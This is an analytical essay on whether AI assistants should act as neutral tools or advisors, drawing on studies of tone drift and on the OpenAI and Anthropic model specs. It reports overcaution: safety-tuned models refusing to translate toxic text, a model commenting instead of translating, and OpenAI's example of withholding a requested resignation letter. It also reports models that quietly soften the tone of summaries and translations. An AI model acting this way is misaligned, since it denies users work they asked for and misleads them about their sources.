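The assistant should state its assumption when another reading is plausible and would change the result enough to matter. For the gravel, a good reply is "2,903 kg if those are US tons, or 3,200 kg if they're metric, which is over your limit." Without the note, the user can't tell what the number means. But someone on a road trip who asks for 40 miles in kilometres needs only "64.4", because road distances aren't measured in nautical miles.

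Models often don't say when they have made an assumption or when information is missing. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the main subject removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for instance, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. They answered in the other 471 cases and got 52% of them wrong. They stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of the 471 answers (5.7%).

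That figure probably understates how often a model would explain which ton it used. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged explanatory notes. A question without a subject is also much harder to repair than one with an ambiguous unit.

Stating an assumption doesn't always solve the problem, either. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested AI agents that research a question and write up the results. When the agents recognised that a request was incomplete, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking. In three of four conditions, the quality of their answers fell further in these cases than when they didn't notice anything was missing, probably because agents notice the larger gaps, which are harder to fill by guessing. A stated assumption works for "ton", which has only a few meanings, but the assistant should ask when the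 user could have meant almost anything.

### Summaries that change the mood of their source

Requests to summarise or translate a text are also instrumental. Tone invariance means that the mood of the person asking shouldn't affect the result, but the assistant should still preserve the tone of the text. If someone receives a threatening letter in a language they can't read, a translation that turns the threat into a complaint is wrong, even if they asked for it calmly. An assistant that ignored all emotional wording would make this mistake.

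*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often summaries change the sentiment of their source. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how often the two labels differed.

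| Model | Amazon reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The average is 21.86%. Most of the changes were to or from neutral, most commonly from positive to neutral in the reviews and from negative to neutral in the interviews. Reversals between positive and negative occurred in fewer than 1% of the interviews and at most 4% of the reviews.

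Some of these changes are probably measurement error. GPT-4o-mini's labels disagreed with the reviewers' star ratings for 8% of a test sample. If it made independent errors at that rate on sources and summaries, it would report a change in about 15% of cases even if nothing had changed, which is about the rate found for three of the four models on reviews. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because GPT-4o-mini would tend to mislabel a mixed review and its summary in the same way. But even a real change of label isn't always a fault. In one published example, a reviewer enjoys a tablet's apps but is returning it because it has too little storage. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary, which ends with the return, seems a fair account of what the reviewer decided.

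Telling the models to keep the original sentiment didn't reliably help. It reduced Phi-3 Mini's rate of changes on reviews from 34.5% to 25.5% but raised Llama 3.2's from 14.9% to 24.0%.

Newer evidence from products in everyday use is more convincing. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political news articles from the browsers Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. But the summaries reduced anger in 56.1% of angry articles and added it to 2.3% of the others. They reduced fear in 21.2% of fearful articles and added it to 11.7% of the others.

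The automatic labels for anger matched human labels only 80% of the time, so some of the "angry" articles may have been calm to begin with. But these labeling errors can't explain the differences between browsers, since Edge toned down 73% of the angry articles and Comet only 42% of the same ones.

Whether a calmer summary is worse depends on what the user wants. For someone who wants to know what happened, less anger may be an improvement, and the summaries also removed the clickbait from most of the articles that used it. But a calmer summary misleads someone who wants to know what a columnist thinks. Xia and colleagues also point out that a journalist's tone can convey how urgent or important an event is. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) found a similar drift in politics, with summaries from nine models tending towards centrist framing.

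Training on people's preferences between replies may be one reason summaries turn neutral. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) report that the sentiment of two small models' summaries varied 30 to 40% less after such training than after supervised fine-tuning alone. A summary that had called a situation "deeply concerning" might now just state the facts. They mainly attribute this to a penalty that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version, but this explanation is less convincing than the finding, because a stronger penalty should make the summaries more like that version's, which were more emotional.

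*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models editing people's essays increased positive wording by 37 to 54%, whereas human editors typically changed any kind of emotional wording by less than 5%. A user who asks a model to tidy a critical essay could therefore get back a more positive one.

### Translations that soften the source

Someone who needs a translation usually can't check it against the source, as a reader of a summary can. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a large translation system, sensibly holds that a translation should faithfully render toxic language in the source and add none. It treats added toxicity as a catastrophic error, along with wrong numbers and units.

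Current systems seem to meet the second half of that standard. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found added toxicity in fewer than 1.5% of translations, but it didn't measure how much toxicity the systems removed.

An AI model may remove much of a text's offensive language when it paraphrases. *What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sentences, many of them offensive, without telling it to tone them down. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then rated the originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale from polite to taboo, without knowing which were which. Taboo sentences dropped by an average of 1.7 levels and derogatory ones by 0.87. In one example, a question about HIV risk opened with a homophobic slur. The paraphrases kept the medical question but replaced the slur with "individual" or dropped it, so a reader would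 not know that the writer had been abusive.

People soften crude language as well. *Netflix versus Google Translate* (Alshalan, Farghal and Haider, 2025) compared Arabic versions of 110 crude expressions from a film. Netflix's subtitles used understatement for 58% of them and Google Translate for 91%. Netflix also cut 15%. A subtitler may have good reasons to soften or cut crude language for a general audience, but those reasons don't apply to someone who wants to know what a letter says.

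Translation preserves ordinary emotion better than it preserves abuse. In *Beyond Semantics*, Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026) had three small models translate Reddit comments into another language and back, then tested how well a classifier could still identify the emotion. The classifier's average score fell by only 2.9 to 4.9 points, depending on the setup, but its score for anger fell by 8 to 11 points even in the best setup. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), classifiers identified moral themes in social media posts almost as well after Claude Sonnet had translated them into Polish.

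Translation seems to narrow the range of politeness in messages. In *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored messages between Wikipedia editors for politeness on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 for messages written in Japanese and 0.09 for messages translated into Japanese from English. Some of that gap could come from differences between the original messages. The standard measures of translation quality didn't detect the loss of style, so a developer could improve a system's quality scores without fixing that loss.

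The studies had mixed results on whether asking a system to preserve tone helps. An instruction to preserve style raised the correlation between the politeness of originals and translations from 0.53 to 0.60 in Havaldar and colleagues' tests, but a similar instruction made almost no difference in Wiśniewski and Czudy's. The direction of the change in tone also varies. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) found that two systems used more emotional words than the Italian science fiction they were translating.

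Sometimes the model comments on the text instead of translating it. In one of Wiśniewski and Czudy's examples, Gemma replaced an insult with a remark that the phrase was offensive and best left untranslated. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that safety-tuned models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, which is a particular problem for moderators who need to find it.

### Assumptions, safety facts and comments

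Gemma's remark was unnecessary, unlike the note about tons. To see the difference, suppose a user asks, "How many ml of paracetamol syrup is 1,000 mg?"

The volume of syrup needed for a 1,000 mg dose depends on the syrup's strength. It is 20 ml if the label says 250 mg per 5 ml, but 41.7 ml if the label says 120 mg per 5 ml. A user who measured out 41.7 ml of the stronger syrup would take about twice the intended dose. The assistant must therefore state the strength it is assuming, or ask for it, whatever the user's reasons for wanting the answer.

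The assistant might also mention that most adults shouldn't take more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours. The conversion is correct without this fact, but it's worth including because an overdose can do serious and lasting damage and the warning takes only a few seconds to read. It also applies to nearly everyone who might ask, so the assistant doesn't have to guess at the user's motives. Few facts meet that standard. Someone who converts a pint of beer to 568 ml doesn't need a reminder about alcohol, and users who see needless warnings learn to skip the important ones.

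"You might be relying on painkillers too much" is a comment on the user's choice. Whether it is true depends on the user's pain, their medical history and what they have already tried, none of which the assistant knows. The assistant should leave the comment out unless the user asks for a view or has mentioned something that makes the concern specific, such as taking the maximum dose every day for a month.

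### Whether choosing what to mention is already advice

Critics could object that these distinctions only disguise the advice. An assistant that mentions the daily limit but not the price of the syrup has decided which matters more to the user. It could strongly influence someone's choice using only true and relevant facts. Conventions aren't neutral either, since someone had to decide that a BMI of 25 counts as overweight.

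An assistant that discloses a conventional choice still leaves the decision with the user, even though the critics are right that complete neutrality is impossible. If it names the price index it used, an employee who thinks another index is fairer can ask for that one instead. Their employer would have got the same first answer to the same question. But "You deserve a raise" contains a judgment about what the employee should want, and switching to another index doesn't remove it.

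This defence has limits because users may not read the note, and the first number they see may influence them even if they do. It also works much better for calculations than for summaries. Summarising a 2,000-word article involves hundreds of small decisions about what to leave out, too many to list in a note. The assistant can at least report the mood it isn't reproducing, in a short sentence such as "The writer is furious about the closure." Users can rarely see the choices made in a translation, so there the assistant has more reason to keep an insult as insulting as the original.

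## What developers tell their models to do

The company that trains an assistant has to decide when it should act as a neutral instrument and when it should advise, because the people and programs that grade its replies need to know which replies to reward. Several companies publish their decisions in a document often called a model spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic in publishing one in September 2026. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have little independent guidance on writing them.

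### OpenAI's rules in October 2025

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", but many of its rules describe something more like a helpful colleague.

The assistant should be warm without being sugary or sounding like a therapist, and should answer simple factual questions briefly. If someone asks for the capital of France, it should name Paris and leave out the country's art and cuisine. In a few examples, though, a plain answer counts as a mistake. When a user finds it "kind of incredible" that planets keep circling the sun and asks how they do it, a correct but detached explanation breaks the rules, as does a gushing one.

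OpenAI also discourages unrequested personal remarks, such as complimenting the user's sense of style when they ask about the weather. Whether the assistant should warn someone depends on how likely the danger is. If someone on a video call walks away from a pan on a lit stove, the assistant should say nothing until it sees dark smoke. This fits the threshold rule for warnings, since an unattended pan usually does no harm, while smoke makes a fire much more likely.

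Before asking a clarifying question, the model should weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against how much the question would inconvenience the user, much as Horvitz's scheduling program did. When someone asks about colleges in Rochester, it should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to cover another Rochester. When someone asks who plays for the Giants, it should ask which of three teams they mean, unless it remembers which one they support.

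When a user supplies text to translate or reformat, the assistant should change only what the user asked it to. In one example, a programmer wants type labels added to a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug that makes it return 0 whenever all the numbers are positive. In a chat, the assistant should add the labels, leave the bug alone and mention it below the code. If the programmer has asked for only the code, the assistant should leave out the note, because another program may be reading the output. This is a good rule for software, but the programmer may never find out about the bug.

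OpenAI's rule against sycophancy comes close to requiring a model to give the same answer whatever the user's tone. Under the rule, the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not change with how the user phrases the question.

OpenAI's resignation letter example fits the idea of a tool least well. A user who is fed up with their job plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. The assistant remembers that the user is saving for a home. In the reply OpenAI approves of, it points out that quitting could delay the purchase and suggests other things to consider first, but doesn't write the letter. Under the rule behind the example, the assistant should give only a brief, respectful note and then accept the user's decision. Writing the letter and adding one sentence about the home below it would have followed that rule better than intruding with advice in place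 of the letter.

### What changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them as follows:

- **Faithfulness to human intent** means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- **Harm minimization** means keeping to firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
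- **Honesty and transparency** mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
- **Human agency** means helping people understand their situation, make their own choices and act on them.
- **Care** means paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

For "What is 15% of 2,340?", all five values support replying "351". They are harder to apply to the tenant who asks how much money the new rent will leave them and doesn't know how they will manage. Agency might favour giving the number and letting the tenant decide what to do, while care might favour saying something about their worry. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the values often conflict.

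OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, including the sections called "Love humanity" and "Be curious". The example about the planets was in "Be curious", and without it, a correct but dry answer is less likely to count as a fault. Mowshowitz thinks removing the two sections was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style. But less pressure to sound fascinated is probably an improvement for someone who only wants a fact.

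A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other clues about what someone wants. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should adjust to this context without generalising too far from it, letting it override the details of a request, or revealing private information. The first two limits could help a user who discussed a divorce in spring and wants to split a bill in autumn.

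Where possible, the model should also use remembered context silently or work it in naturally. This avoids awkward remarks about its memory, but it creates the kind of hidden mode change that surprised pilots. If an old memory makes a reply gentler or more cautious, the user may have no way to tell why.

OpenAI's most relevant new passage warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that only follows instructions literally, or only tries to please, is least useful in situations the user did not foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations that might change the user's mind, then leave the decision to them. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision they have already made.

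In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made the change because its models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand intentions and values as well as specific instructions. That reason is much stronger for an assistant that can send emails than for one that only converts miles into kilometres. Mowshowitz considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice, so most users who ask for a calculation may notice little difference.

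### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It mostly explains why Anthropic wants certain behavior, with a few firm rules for especially dangerous cases.

Anthropic asks Claude to interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its arguments rewritten. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request. A programmer who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but need not fix them. OpenAI's rule for chats leads to the same result.

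Under the constitution, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it their way. By the same reasoning, Claude would write the resignation letter and could mention its concern.

Anthropic tells Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as what they want at the moment. In one example, a user asks for help fixing their code and says their boss will fire them if they can't. Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Anthropic deliberately leaves that decision to the model. This lets Claude respond differently to a joke about an angry boss and a real threat of dismissal, but it makes the reply harder to predict.

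Anthropic also warns against paternalism. It lists needless caveats and unrequested lectures as faults of an overcautious assistant, and it accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

Claude can adapt its tone to the setting or a user's request, but its values should stay the same. This approach lets the model choose a tone for each conversation, unlike the training scheme that assigned a tone to each kind of task.

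### Setting the role without guessing

Developers and users can also tell an assistant directly how to behave. A company that builds a product on a model usually gives the model standing instructions that users don't see. Users can write their own, such as "give me numbers without commentary". Some products also have personality settings. In December 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose more or less warmth and enthusiasm.

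These instructions can conflict with each other and with the developer's defaults, so OpenAI ranks them. The table shows the five levels in the October 2025 text, with example rules for each. According to Mowshowitz, the ranking is essentially the same in the 2026 version.

| Level | Who can override the rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Try to prevent imminent harm; don't encourage self-harm |
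| System | OpenAI | Follow applicable laws |
| Developer | Companies that build products on the model | Give information on legal, medical and financial matters, not definitive advice |
| User | Companies and users, if they do so explicitly | Don't be sycophantic; be supportive when users discuss their mental health; don't make unrequested changes to supplied text |
| Guideline | Companies and users, even by implication | Be warm; sound professional; ask clarifying questions when appropriate; don't make unprompted personal comments |

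Warmth is in the bottom row, so a user can switch it off with a terse message or an explicit request. Warnings about immediate danger are in the top row, so "numbers only" doesn't switch them off. This reduces the risk of a forgotten setting causing a disaster, but it doesn't cover milder needs. The tenant is in no immediate danger, so if the assistant had been told to give only numbers, "650" would be the correct reply.

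When a company's instructions conflict with a user's, the company's take priority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The assistant should say that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance as about 150 million kilometres. Leaving out the restriction breaks OpenAI's rules because it misleads the user. A company can make the assistant a narrower tool, but by default the assistant shouldn't hide a restriction that affects the answer.

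If two messages at the same level conflict, the later one takes priority. A user who has asked for bare numbers and later types "What would you do about this?" should therefore get an opinion. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI tells the model to lean towards assuming that earlier messages are still relevant, while considering how much time has passed. That helps with a follow-up such as "And the rest?", but it could also lead the model to answer a chemistry question in the tone it used to discuss a breakup.

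OpenAI also limits personalisation in ChatGPT, which should never override a rule above the guideline level. A warmth setting can therefore make replies friendlier or cooler, but it should not make them more sycophantic or change the facts they state. Training may not fully achieve this, since asking for warmth in a prompt lowered accuracy in some of the earlier experiments. Cooler replies also don't necessarily contain fewer additions.

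Anthropic's order is similar. The company sets the outer limits, businesses that build on Claude can adjust its behavior within them, and users can adjust it within what the business allows. A business can confine Claude to a narrow task, but it can't stop Claude from telling users what it can't help with, or from giving basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

### How closely models follow the rules

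OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and it has tried to measure the gap. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe the test:

1. They divided the Model Spec into 225 specific points and used models such as GPT-5 to help write 596 short conversations that test them. At least one researcher reviewed each conversation.
2. Each conversation has a short note on what would count as following the rule. In one, the developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The model must write one.
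3. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7. The reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

| Model | Share of replies that followed the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The 17-point rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking is about 100 conversations, far too many to be chance. Part of that rise is unsurprising, because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models. The two-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 conversations, which is weak evidence that either is better. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own replies, which may have raised its score.

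GPT-5 Thinking scored at least 10 points higher than GPT-4o in almost every major section of the Model Spec. The gap was nearly 30 points in "Do the best work", which contains the rules on supplied text and on leaving out commentary when a program will read the output. Guo and Wolfe credit OpenAI's work on personality for some of the improvement.

But the test can't show how well a model avoids intrusion or notices a need. It averages fewer than three conversations per point, and they are simple, everyday cases. It also counts a minor lapse of style as heavily as a dangerous mistake. In the haiku example, the developer's instruction determines what the model should do, so the model doesn't have to work out what the user needs. *SpecEval* (2025), which also tests models against their developers' published rules, reports that significant gaps remain.

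The results are from March 2026, so they measure how well models followed the earlier text. A model could have scored points for enthusiasm that OpenAI no longer asks for. The test also couldn't cover the new guidance on context or on guessing what users "really" want.

### Whether an assistant should look beyond the request

The assistant's limited knowledge of the user is a strong argument for making it a predictable tool. The user who is quitting tomorrow may have signed a contract with another company, or may have a manager they can't face for another day. The assistant knows only that they once mentioned saving for a home, perhaps months ago. Users can predict and check a reply that does what they asked, but they may not know when the assistant is acting on a guess about their deeper wishes. A popular assistant also repeats the same guess across millions of conversations, so a mild preference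 for caution could influence many resignations.

People may also come to rely on an assistant's judgment without noticing. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 68,000 prompts and found that people increasingly treated chatbots as authorities on subjective personal questions. The researchers also analyzed the chat histories of 52 volunteers, who often didn't realize they did this and were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. The volunteers may partly have been reacting to how the researchers described their behavior. But Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), based on 1.5 million Claude conversations, also reports that the potential for AI to undermine users' judgment appears to be growing. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots give people an illusion of control, and calls for more AI systems that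 don't hold conversations.

Those who want an assistant to notice unstated needs reply that a request rarely covers everything someone wants. People can't ask about a problem they haven't noticed, so a user who converts a dose of syrup with the wrong strength in mind won't ask whether the strength is right. Respecting someone's decision is also worth more when they have the facts they would want before making it. An assistant that stays silent out of respect may let them make a mistake that a decent colleague would have pointed out.

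People who favor the tool view can accept warnings about danger, since these depend on facts that matter to nearly everyone. For milder needs, they answer that users can ask. The tenant who wants help with a budget only needs to type one more line. This works for people who know help is available and feel able to request it, but less well for someone ashamed of their finances.

Those who want assistants to give advice answer the charge of paternalism by saying that mentioning a concern doesn't take the decision away from the user. OpenAI and Anthropic both take this position, and it is convincing as long as the assistant also does what the user asked. OpenAI's resignation example shows how easily mentioning a concern can turn into delaying the task. A user who has to argue with software before it will write a letter has lost some control, even if they eventually get the letter.

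When the assistant should raise a concern depends on whether the user can undo the result. A draft letter does nothing until someone sends it, so the assistant can write it first and put any concern below. If the assistant is about to send the letter itself, it should raise a serious concern first, because a note afterwards would come too late. This makes the new Model Spec's example of the angry email more convincing.

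Mowshowitz complains instead that many of the new examples avoid the hard cases. Their answers are "overdetermined", meaning that several principles lead to the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model, or a reader, what to do when the principles conflict.

A harder example would be a user who mentioned a past eating disorder a year ago and now asks how many calories are in a cheese sandwich. The question is a lookup, and the figure is probably on the packet. The disclosure is old but could still matter a great deal. An assistant that follows the request faithfully would give the number, while one concerned for the user might ask a gentle question. Silently leaving out the number would be the worst choice, because the user couldn't tell why it was missing.

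Giving only the calorie count seems right here. Adding a comment would show the user that the assistant is still watching what they eat because of something they said a year ago, and most people who ask about a sandwich are just having lunch. If the same user asked for a very low daily calorie target, the assistant should decline to set one and explain why. Thoughtful people would disagree about many requests between these two, such as a third question about calories in one afternoon. Developers could make their rules much clearer by publishing their answers to a few of these.
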